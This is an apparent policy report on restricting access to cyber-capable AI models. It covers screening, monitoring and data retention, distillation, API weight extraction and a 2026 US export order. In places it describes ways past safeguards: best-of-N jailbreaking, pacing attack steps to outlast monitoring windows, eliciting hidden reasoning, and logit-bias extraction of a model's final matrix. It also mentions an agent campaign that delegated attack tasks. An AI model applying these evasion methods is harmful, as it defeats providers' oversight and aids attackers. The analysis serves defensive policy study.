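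The checks wrongly refuse 990 honest applicants. These make up more than nine in ten refusals, even though the checks are right about 90% of honest applicants, because honest applicants far outnumber malicious ones. If everyone refused could try once more, and the second check were as accurate as the first and independent of it, 891 more honest applicants would get in, leaving 99 wrongly refused. About five more malicious applicants would also get in, doubling the number admitted to ten. Real second attempts wouldn't be independent, since a small firm that lacked two certified testers last week probably still lacks them, while persistent impostors can learn from a refusal.

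The provider then has to find five malicious customers among 8,915. If its monitoring flags all five and wrongly flags 1% of the honest customers, staff would have to investigate 94 accounts, 89 of them honest. A provider that cut off every flagged account would mostly be cutting off defenders, so it needs people or better evidence to tell the malicious customers from the honest ones.

Monitoring has to catch stolen accounts as well as applicants who lied. If thieves took over 0.1% of honest customers' accounts in a year, they would control about nine, more than the number of malicious applicants who got through screening. Better identity checks at application wouldn't prevent these thefts, because the accounts' owners were honest. A provider therefore has to watch for sudden changes in how a trusted customer uses the model, and sign-in and device requirements may matter as much as the application.

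### Verification and access failures

Screening can also fail because of a fault in the screening system. By late November 2026, OpenAI had corrected a technical issue in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual Daybreak Blue accounts. It called this "our error" and apologised.

OpenAI didn't describe the fault or say how many accounts it affected. The removal suggests that the system had approved people without checking them properly, but OpenAI has not confirmed this or reported any misuse. It asked affected users to apply again under its current requirements and did not promise to restore their access. Honest researchers could therefore lose the tool in the middle of their work.

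*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of a more serious case, in which a handful of people in a private online chat group had used Claude Mythos Preview without authorisation since April 7, the day Anthropic announced it. One of them reportedly worked for an Anthropic contractor. Bloomberg reported that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks. The Next Web adds that the group supported its claim of access with screenshots and a live demonstration.

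Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no evidence that the access had reached its core systems or extended beyond the vendor's environment. It did not confirm the group's account in full, and it appears not to have published an outcome.

Quiroz-Gutierrez describes people using the model and doesn't report that they obtained its weights, although the headline uses the word "leaked". Anthropic could therefore cut them off, but the group reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published its story on April 21, two weeks after the announcement. Anthropic either had not noticed the access or had not yet managed to stop it.

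David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such an incident "was bound to happen" because about 40 companies had the model and thousands of their employees could probably use it. That is a good argument for user limits, which Anthropic's higher tiers now have. Lindner's other conclusion, that China must already have broken in because a random chat group had, is a guess. The group reportedly had help from someone with inside access, and its success doesn't show that anyone else had the same opportunity.

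The June suspicions of Chinese access to Mythos 5, the successor model, are separate and unconfirmed. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026) bases its account on a Semafor report that cited one unnamed person.

If Bloomberg's account is right, no check on applicants would have prevented the April access, because the person who reportedly helped already worked for one of Anthropic's suppliers. The October rules require background checks and company-controlled devices from customers who want Red Team Access. To close the route the group reportedly used, Anthropic would have to impose similar conditions on its own contractors and limit what each can access.

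## Monitoring use and limiting what can be copied

Screening applicants can't prevent every kind of misuse. An honest hospital can have its access key stolen, employ someone who sells exploits on the side, or run an AI agent that goes beyond its instructions. The provider then has to detect the problem from the requests it receives.

### Misuse that shows only across requests

A classifier that checks one request at a time can miss an attack whose steps each look harmless. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example in the Axios article *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A system administrator might ask any of these questions, but someone who asks all of them about the same company may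 be preparing a break-in.

Attackers can also keep trying. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. As a hypothetical example, if a classifier had a 99.5% chance of blocking each variation, independently of the others, an attacker who sent 500 would still have about a 92% chance of getting at least one through.

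A provider could catch this attack without storing any text by counting how often each account triggers a block. Counting wouldn't help with Houze's example, because none of her questions would trigger a block. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Greyhound Research analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia says that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information.

Stolen credentials are also hard to spot, because each of the thief's requests may look like one from the hospital's own team. Only the pattern of use changes, for example when work starts at odd hours or moves to somebody else's servers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some of the attempted misuse the company saw in 2026 involved stolen or misappropriated business credentials.

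Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes a larger case from Anthropic's September threat report. In an operation against about 50 organisations, an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. The case is good evidence that attackers spread their work across sessions, but it doesn't show how much sooner stored records would have exposed them.

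### Why some customers can't let a provider keep their data

Many businesses had been buying AI services under zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider doesn't store prompts and outputs after processing them. (There are exceptions. OpenAI still keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report them.)

Banks, law firms and drug companies often work under rules about who may see privileged legal documents, non-public information or drug-safety reports. If a bank lets an AI company store such material, the AI company becomes another trusted data vendor, and the bank has to notify its customers, amend contracts and satisfy its own rules on storage and auditing. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, Anthropic's customers objected to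 Anthropic's staff reviewing the material, not to review itself, because their own staff were already trained and cleared to read it and Anthropic's were not.

Security teams have another reason to worry, because their prompts may describe flaws they haven't fixed yet. Anyone who broke into a store of these prompts would have a list of ways to attack many companies.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic nonetheless requires all prompts and outputs for its Mythos-class models to be retained for 30 days, on every platform that offers them. The rule took effect on June 9, 2026, the day Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it covers the public Fable models as well as the restricted Mythos ones. The late November version of Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Customers can keep zero retention for older models, but only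 in a separate workspace. The Cyber Verification Program also requires retention.

By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, one of a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log that the reviewer can't alter records the access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. The data stays with the cloud company on Amazon Bedrock and Google's Agent Platform, but Anthropic handles it on Claude Platform on AWS. Eligible organisations can add encryption keys that they manage themselves.

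In an August risk report that Axios quotes, Anthropic predicted that the retention rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". Companies rarely take on such risks voluntarily, so Anthropic probably believed it needed the records.

Help Net Security points out that Anthropic argued for storing data for "a meaningful period of time" but did not explain why that period should be 30 days. An attacker who waited five weeks between steps would never have two steps in the stored data at once, unless the first had already been flagged. Storing data for longer would catch slower attackers, but it would also expose more data to theft and give customers more to object to.

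### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

On August 19, 2026, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* previewed Private Safety Processing, which is meant to find patterns across requests without letting OpenAI's staff read the requests.

Under zero retention, the customer's content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing an option in which OpenAI stores the content, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. In both cases, automated systems examine related requests together. When they find a risk, OpenAI receives the alert's category and severity and uses them to decide whether to act against the account. The customer receives the full alert and investigates it using its own records. If it appeals, it can choose to show OpenAI the relevant material.

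According to Gogia in CBINEWS, Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the case details and the provider to keep only the alert. He thought that OpenAI's design was feasible, since security products have worked from derived signals for a generation, but that its results would be hard to verify.

If OpenAI receives a severe cyber alert about a firm that tests other companies' defences, the alert alone is weak evidence of misuse, because the firm's authorised work looks like an attack. Suspending the firm may interrupt a legitimate test, while asking it for an explanation lets the suspect choose which evidence OpenAI sees.

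### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On September 1 Anthropic moved much closer to OpenAI's position by announcing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. It designed them with more than 100 customers, including members of a group that represents the security chiefs of the largest American banks. Customers still have to keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days, but they can store them in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys.

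Anthropic's software has to read the stored data to detect problems. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the cloud service runs this software in occasional 15-minute scans. The scans look for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, signs of stolen credentials, and AI agents that exceed their users' intentions. On Bedrock and on deployments that Google manages, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the data never leaves its environment.

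A scan that finds a suspicious pattern creates a record called a Safety Case. Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, lists its contents as the category of harm, the status of the case and the IDs of the flagged transcripts. The record doesn't contain the prompts or responses. The customer's security team collects the record from the cloud account or through an API.

In September Anthropic emphasised that flags would go directly to the customer. By the launch in November, it was clear that Anthropic would learn of them too. Metz says Anthropic gets an alert but can't open the related data, and Abdullahi adds that the customer's team reports back after its review.

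What that team reads is less clear. Abdullahi describes staff reviewing the flagged transcripts. But Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's documentation, reports that the safety records are in a protected format that the customer's staff can't read directly. Both accounts can be true if the team looks up the transcript numbers in the customer's ordinary logs. If the customer kept no such logs, the team would receive an alert but have little to investigate.

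On the Claude Platform, the protection covers requests sent through the main API for messages, but it doesn't automatically extend to uploaded files, the results of batch jobs or sessions of Anthropic's hosted agents. A bank that moved a sensitive task to one of those features would have to check again where the data goes.

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
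|---|---|---|---|
| Where the data sits | With Anthropic, or with the cloud company on Bedrock and Google's Agent Platform | On the customer's infrastructure, or encrypted on OpenAI's | In the customer's cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | The host, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer | The customer |
| What reaches the provider | Flagged conversations, where the platform supports human review | Category and severity of the alert | An alert and monitoring metadata |
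| Who reviews an alert | Approved Anthropic staff | The customer; OpenAI decides whether to act | The customer, which reports back |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force by default | Rolling out since September | Public beta for eligible customers since November 23 |

### What customers could use by December 2026

Only the 30-day rule was in general use by early December. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards was still in beta and could change. It was open to eligible customers on Anthropic's own platform, Amazon and Google, but not yet on Microsoft Foundry. While they waited for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, some eligible customers could use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal work, under a temporary arrangement that Anthropic could withdraw.

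OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing in September, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). By late November it was half of a business package called Private Intelligence. The other half, Private Inference, had reached only a small group of test customers, as 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026) reports. Private Inference uses confidential computing to isolate prompts while the model processes them, whereas zero retention only governs what happens to the text afterwards.

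Monitoring isn't universal either. OpenAI claims to monitor its frontier models across "most internal and external deployment settings" (*Managing frontier AI risk*, November 18, 2026).

### When the customer is the suspect

Records held by the customer work well when the customer is the victim. If someone steals a water utility's key and uses it at three in the morning, the utility's security team can find out within minutes whether a colleague was working late, while Anthropic's reviewers would have to ask the utility.

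Scanners that send misuse alerts to the customer work badly when the customer is the attacker. The alert goes to the people responsible for the misuse, who can reply that the work was authorised, and the provider can't open the transcripts to check. A customer that controls the storage and the keys might also be able to lock the scanner out, so the provider would have to treat missing records as a warning sign.

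Even without human review, Anthropic's real-time classifiers still run on every request, and it can cut off a customer after repeated alerts. It also decides who is eligible. Giving up human review is reasonable for a large regulated bank, which has much to lose and is unlikely to be a front for criminals, but not for a small, little-known testing firm. For that firm, the 30-day rule gives Anthropic better evidence.

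It is hard for outsiders to judge how well either company's system works, because their announcements don't include how many attacks cross-request monitoring has caught or how many honest customers it has flagged. Help Net Security adds that Anthropic hasn't disclosed how long a period its scans cover, so outsiders can't work out how slowly an attacker would have to go to escape them.

### The restriction on Amazon Bedrock

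In October, Bedrock customers could join the Cyber Verification Program only if they were exempt from data retention, even though the program generally requires retention. Other Bedrock customers accepted retention but couldn't join because Bedrock had no human review. The lack of review didn't rule out exempt customers, because Anthropic had already accepted that it would have no stored conversations of theirs to review.

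Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is a more lasting solution for eligible Bedrock customers, because it doesn't need Anthropic's staff to read anything. A small security company on Bedrock that isn't eligible would have to use another route, such as Claude Platform on AWS.

### Outputs that work without the model

A provider can monitor what customers do with a model, but the model's answers still leave the provider's servers. In security work, an answer may be a working exploit, which anyone who has it can run without the model.

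The defences that protect weights don't help here. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its systems, which slows down a thief because weight files are huge. But a 20-kilobyte exploit is more than 17 million times smaller than the 350-gigabyte file in the earlier example, and the model sends it to the user as an ordinary answer. Limiting the number of requests also has little effect, since a criminal may need only one good answer.

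A provider can block a dangerous answer before sending it, or recognise afterwards that it sent one. If it finds out afterwards, stored records may still be useful. For example, if the answer contained a software exploit and the provider can tell which flaw it uses, the provider can warn the software's maker, who may be able to issue a patch before a criminal uses the exploit. Under the customer-held designs, the provider sees only a category and not the exploit, so it can't give that warning unless the customer shares the details.

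### Distillation

A customer can also use a large number of answers to copy some of the model's abilities. The copier collects prompts, sends them to the stronger model (the teacher) and records its answers. It then trains its own model (the student) to produce the same answers, by minimising

L(θ) = −Σ log P(y | x; θ)

Here x is a prompt, y is the teacher's answer and θ are the student's weights. The loss falls as the student assigns higher probability to y. The copier never sees the teacher's weights, but it needs a reasonably capable model of its own and the processors to train it. The student learns only what the answers reveal.

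Developers routinely use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own models, but they object when rivals distil their models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The main targets included coding, reasoning and the use of software tools.

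Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. Anthropic reported that it had traced the campaigns through internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic detected it. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

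If an average answer had 2,000 tokens, which is a guess, the copiers' 16 million exchanges would give them 32 billion tokens of training text. That is little compared with the trillions of tokens used in a large model's initial training, but a lot for the later stage in which developers teach a model particular skills. DeepSeek's share would be only about 300 million tokens. Carefully chosen prompts could still make that useful, but it can't explain much of a frontier model's general ability.

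Price would not have stopped a well-funded developer from buying 32 billion output tokens. They would have cost $800,000 at $25 per million, the rate for Anthropic's best widely available model that spring, or $4 million at Mythos Preview's rate of $125 per million.

Anthropic's account deserves some caution because the company was accusing competitors and used the episode to argue for tighter American controls on chip exports, which it already supported. Its figures count requests and don't measure any improvement in the rivals' models. Measuring that would require training the same student model with and without Claude's answers. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, accused Anthropic of taking training data on a massive scale itself. That may be a fair complaint about consistency, but it doesn't bear on whether the campaigns took place.

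Google had described a similar case earlier that month, in which somebody sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts designed to make it reveal its reasoning. Both accounts show that organised groups will try to copy a hosted model, but they predate the announcement of Mythos Preview, so they are not evidence that anyone has copied its hacking skills. Anthropic later included distillation among the subjects that Fable 5's classifiers cover.

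### Recovering part of a model through its API

Distillation imitates a model's behaviour. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini, Daniel Paleka and colleagues went further and recovered some of the weights of commercial models by sending ordinary API requests.

Their attack used the last step of the model's calculation. At that point the model has reduced the whole text to a list of h numbers. It multiplies this list by a matrix W to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

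z = W·g

Here g is the list of h numbers and z is the list of scores. The vocabulary may have 50,000 tokens while h is only 1,000 or 2,000, so the 50,000 scores in each z can vary in only h independent ways. An attacker who collects the scores for more than h different prompts can find h by counting the independent directions among them. The attacker can also recover W from the same scores, apart from an unknown h-by-h matrix that mixes up its columns.

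The APIs returned probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens, but they let customers add a bias to make chosen tokens more likely. The researchers used the bias to push one token after another into that group, then worked backwards to each token's original score.

The attack in "Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" recovered the whole final matrix of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. It showed that h, the model's hidden dimension, was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. The researchers also found h for the much more widely used GPT-3.5 Turbo, and estimated that recovering its final matrix would cost less than $2,000. They warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to defend against the attack. One defence the paper discusses is to stop customers from using logit bias and requesting token probabilities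 in the same query.

This was still very far from obtaining a usable copy, because nobody could run a model with the final matrix alone. In Meta's OPT-175B, whose architecture is public, h is 12,288 and the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the final matrix holds some 618 million of the model's 175 billion weights, or about 0.35%. The attack doesn't extend to the remaining layers, which do most of the computation. It depends on the last step being a single multiplication, whereas the earlier layers combine many multiplications with operations that can't be undone in the same way.

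The result matters mainly as a warning about interfaces. OpenAI and Google had each offered two features that were harmless separately but together let an attacker cheaply extract information the company meant to keep secret.

### Rate limits, account linking and restricted outputs

A provider can slow copying with a rate limit, which caps the requests an account may send. A copier that wants M exchanges in d days needs M / (c × d) accounts if each account may send c requests a day. To collect 16 million exchanges in 60 days under a cap of 100 a day, it would need about 2,700 accounts. A cap of ten a day would raise that to about 27,000, close to the number Anthropic says the three companies used together. So a determined copier could get round even a cap this strict, but a security team running an agent on a large codebase would reach it in minutes.

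Rate limits therefore need account linking, which means working out that many accounts belong to the same customer. Accounts may share a payment method, send prompts with the same structure, or start and stop together. Anthropic reports that it connected about 24,000 accounts in this way, which is some evidence that linking can work. But it connected many of them only after they had made millions of requests, and its figures can't include accounts that it failed to find. Linking also needs records that cover many customers. If each customer's records are stored separately, the provider may have to rely on payment details, internet addresses and the timing of requests.

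The third method is to restrict what the API returns. This worked against the attack by Carlini and colleagues because it removed information the attack needed. It works less well against distillation, because the student model learns from the answers, and a provider can't withhold those from a paying customer. Some providers hide the model's detailed reasoning or show only a summary, which leaves a copier with less to learn from. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek responded to such limits by asking Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer.

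None of the three methods has a published measure of how much copying it prevents. They are also better suited to anonymous accounts than to approved organisations, because a copier approved under an organisation's name wouldn't need thousands of false accounts. Anthropic limits Red Team Access to 75 users, but one user can write a program that sends a million requests. To catch this kind of copying, the provider would have to notice that a customer's prompts covered far too many subjects for its stated work, or that they looked like exercises for training a model. That requires monitoring across requests, and the examples Anthropic has given of what Enterprise Frontier Safeguards looks for do not include distillation.

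## Who can withdraw access

A provider can cut off a customer that misuses a hosted model. But in June 2026, after an order from the US government, customers who had not been accused of misuse lost access to Anthropic's two strongest models for almost three weeks.

### What a provider can take back

Under the October 2026 rules of its Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic may "review, narrow, or withdraw" any approval. The rules don't set a notice period or list the grounds. Approved customers must still follow Anthropic's usage policy, so a breach would be an obvious ground. A customer that has negotiated its own contract may have more protection.

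Narrowing a team's access could mean moving it from Red Team Access to Defense Access, where it could still analyse malware but not develop exploits. After a full withdrawal, the team could presumably still use the models that anyone can pay to use, with their ordinary safeguards, unless Anthropic also closed the team's account.

Suppose a Dutch power company loses access to a Mythos model after two months of use. It keeps everything it has saved, including patches, test exploits, its own logs and reports of flaws, all of which it can use without the model. But it can no longer have the model search new code, check whether a patch fixes a flaw, or explain a finding its engineers don't understand. If an AI agent was halfway through reviewing a large codebase, the company also loses any conclusions the agent hadn't saved.

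A company that loses access to the model does not immediately become easier to attack. It falls behind gradually, as its software changes and attackers get better tools. If the model had found 300 flaws and the company had fixed only 40, its engineers could still work on the other 260.

### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on June 12, it received a letter from the US Commerce Department, which administers most American export controls. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

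Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that "foreign national" in the order meant anyone who was not a US citizen or lawful resident, as well as any organisation incorporated outside the US. American citizens could in principle have kept using the models. But the order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night.

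Asking each user for a passport would not have solved the problem quickly. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's advice to clients, points out that many requests come from internal tools and automated agents. An American hospital's coding tool might send a request to Fable on behalf of a French contractor, and Anthropic would see only the hospital's credential.

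Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. Those presumably included Mythos Preview, the older model that Project Glasswing members had been using since April, but Anthropic didn't name it.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objection

The letter didn't explain the national security concern. Anthropic understood it to be a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards, that Amazon researchers had found. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, gave the fullest account of the government's position. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He claimed that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and described the export control as a reluctant last resort.

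Anthropic said the technique had exposed a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. On June 30 it added that, in one case, Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic reported that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

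Anthropic ran this comparison itself and badly wanted this result. But it named the models, and the government and Amazon both had the original report, so they could have exposed a false claim. If Anthropic was right, suspending Fable took very little away from attackers. Officials could still reasonably have wanted to test whether the same technique would unlock anything worse.

A weakness in Fable's safeguards is also a poor reason to suspend Mythos 5, which Anthropic deliberately released to vetted partners without the cybersecurity safeguards. The reports of suspected Chinese access would better explain why the order included Mythos 5, but they remain unconfirmed.

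Anthropic also argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied that standard to every company. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law, with clear standards and technical evidence.

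Some observers suspected a political motive, because Anthropic was already fighting the Department of War in court and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. But two weeks later the White House asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). That makes it less likely that the government was concerned only with Anthropic, although Anthropic received an order rather than a request.

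### How access came back

On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of trusted American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. AFP's *US Authorizes Limited Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) describes them as a small group of cybersecurity firms. The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) reports more than 100 companies and institutions.

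Lutnick's letter, quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), also covered foreign employees of the listed organisations and of Anthropic. Anthropic therefore only had to know which organisation a request came from, not the nationality of the person making it. The letter did not help organisations that were not on the list.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day on Anthropic's own products, and Anthropic promised to restore it on the cloud platforms as quickly as possible. Mythos 5 had already returned for the organisations on Lutnick's list, but on June 30 Anthropic was still working with the government on access for other Glasswing members, including the international ones. On July 1 Anthropic announced that it had restored access to both models, but did not say whether that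 included every Glasswing member.

Before Commerce lifted the licence requirement, Anthropic trained the classifier described earlier to block the reported technique. Lutnick wrote on social media that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, although no American law required the department's approval for a model release. According to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*, Anthropic also agreed to notify the government of malicious activity involving its models and to work with it on security for future releases. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

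### When giving access counts as an export

Export controls usually apply to goods, software or technical information that someone sends abroad. American law also covers deemed exports, in which someone releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States. For example, if an engineer in California gives controlled chip designs to an Indian colleague in the same office who isn't a permanent resident, the law treats this as an export to India.

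The US Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it a private "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* reports that it has done this fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. The Anthropic letter was broader than any before it because it covered every foreign national. One of the rules Commerce cited deals with military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia, China and Venezuela, yet the order applied equally to civilians from other countries, such as a nurse in Canada.

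Lawyers disagreed about what, if anything, Anthropic exports when a foreigner uses a hosted model. The weights are the easiest case. Rozenshtein calls them "the actual technology item itself", so giving them to a foreign national probably counts as releasing technology. But customers never receive the weights, so a control limited to them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom might be needed to fix the weakness.

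The government could instead argue that some of the model's answers are controlled technology, since export rules cover information necessary to develop certain cyberattack tools. Rozenshtein finds this arguable. The argument would justify blocking dangerous answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters don't work. Harvard Law Review adds that Commerce named the two models in its letter and did not mention particular answers.

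Under the broadest theory, giving someone access to a model counts as releasing it. Harvard Law Review calls this "a considerable stretch", because a user sends a prompt and gets a reply without seeing the weights, design or code. In 2016 the US Commerce Department explained that potential access to a technology is not a release unless it reveals the technology. The department had also treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.

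Commerce's best reply may be that a foreign company can copy some of the model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic's own complaints about Chinese developers would support this argument. Harvard Law Review compares distillation with reverse-engineering a program from its object code, the form that a computer runs. That is possible but laborious, and the rules exclude object code from deemed exports. Distillation takes a very large number of requests, so the comparison is persuasive for ordinary users but less so for a customer that sends millions of prompts. Commerce could therefore still argue for a narrower control on bulk use.

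Rozenshtein, the more sympathetic to the government, thought export law provided a plausible framework, but even he considered it far from clear that remote use was an export. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. These legal doubts did little to protect customers in practice, because Anthropic obeyed within hours and a lawsuit takes much longer.

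### What has changed since June

In November 2026 Commerce issued an interim rule on remote access to computing power. Chinese companies that couldn't buy advanced American chips had been renting them in other countries. The rule requires a licence to use such chips to supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. It took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule concerns chips and data centres, and does not settle whether a prompt to Claude is an export.

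The November rule may still help the government in a future dispute about models. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes Commerce's earlier advice that supplying computing power was outside the rules, because the supplier sent the user no commodity, software or technology. Much of the argument against the June order relied on that advice, and the new rule departs from it. However, a court might distinguish the two cases, because Commerce can link the November rule to physical chips that were exported.

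The same rule formally rescinded the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which had put some model weights on the list of controlled items. Commerce had already abandoned the Diffusion Rule in May 2025.

Congress could settle the question by passing the proposed Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce control foreigners' remote access to any item covered by the export rules. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a think-tank brief, says the bill could affect how Commerce interprets its power over AI models as well as chips. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reported on July 30 that the Senate had still not voted on it. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that in early December congressional leaders agreed to add three other bills on chips and chipmaking equipment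 to the annual defence bill. Those bills had not become law either.

### Government review before release and before approval

The US government also influences access without compelling developers. On June 2, ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reports that it asks American developers to voluntarily let the government test the cybersecurity abilities of their most powerful models up to 30 days before wider release. In May, Trump had shelved an earlier draft that reportedly set the period at 90 days.

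Anthropic says that the US government was among those who tested Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. The government still ordered the suspension three days after the launch. Anthropic has since promised officials earlier access to its models, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for their own tests.

Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Its draft has four criteria:

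- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn the result into an attack
- how easily other people can find the technique

If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. With the scale, officials and companies could at least argue about the same measurements, but it would be voluntary and wouldn't prevent Commerce from sending another letter.

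OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the executive order "gets the balance right". Weeks later, when the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, the company said this kind of approval process should not become the long-term default. A company can legally decline such a request, but OpenAI had just seen the government force its main rival to withdraw two models, which gave it a strong reason to cooperate.

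Anthropic also reviews new applicants for Specialized Access together with the US government. It didn't specify in its October rules whether officials can veto an applicant, or whether existing Glasswing members will need approval for later models. A Dutch grid operator that applies may therefore depend on the opinion of American officials from the start.

### What foreign organisations learned about dependence

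Foreign organisations had only just joined Project Glasswing when the order barred foreign nationals from using the newest version of the model without an American licence. The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, had told Information Age in early June, less than two weeks before the order, that it welcomed Anthropic's decision to admit the Australian government and Australian companies.

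There is little public evidence of what these newcomers concluded. In a business guide published during the suspension, Digital Applied (2026) called government export controls a distinct kind of vendor risk, but this was general advice, not a foreign member's view. The order in which access returned is better evidence of their position. American organisations on Lutnick's list got Mythos 5 back after two weeks, while foreign members waited longer for reasons unrelated to their own conduct.

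An interruption also uses up time that defenders have before attackers get a similar model. In the earlier notation, with access on day t, r days of work and attackers equipped on day a, an organisation that loses access for s days and can do nothing useful in the meantime is ready in time only if

t + r + s ≤ a

At the early end of Anthropic's forecast, an organisation selected on June 2 had at most 183 days. A 19-day interruption would use up about a tenth of that. A team that had just started searching for flaws would lose nearly all 19 days, but one that had already found many could spend the time patching them.

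### Four ways to prepare, and what they cost

| Remedy | What it helps with | What it leaves exposed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice period in the contract | A provider's decision to retire a model or change its terms | Government orders and suspected misuse | Bargaining power, and perhaps a higher price |
| Second provider | A fault or dispute at one company | Orders that cover both companies | Another approval, more testing and staff training |
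| Weaker local model | Any remote shutdown | Work that needs the strongest model | Processors, staff and poorer results |
| Locally held frontier weights | Any remote shutdown | Theft, and loss of updates | The provider's consent, processors and very strong security |

A notice period has little downside for a customer who can get one. It would give the Dutch power company time to finish a search and save the results before the provider retires a model. But Anthropic would have had to obey the June order even if its contracts required notice. A provider would also want an exception for suspected misuse, because a month's notice would give a thief another month of access to the model.

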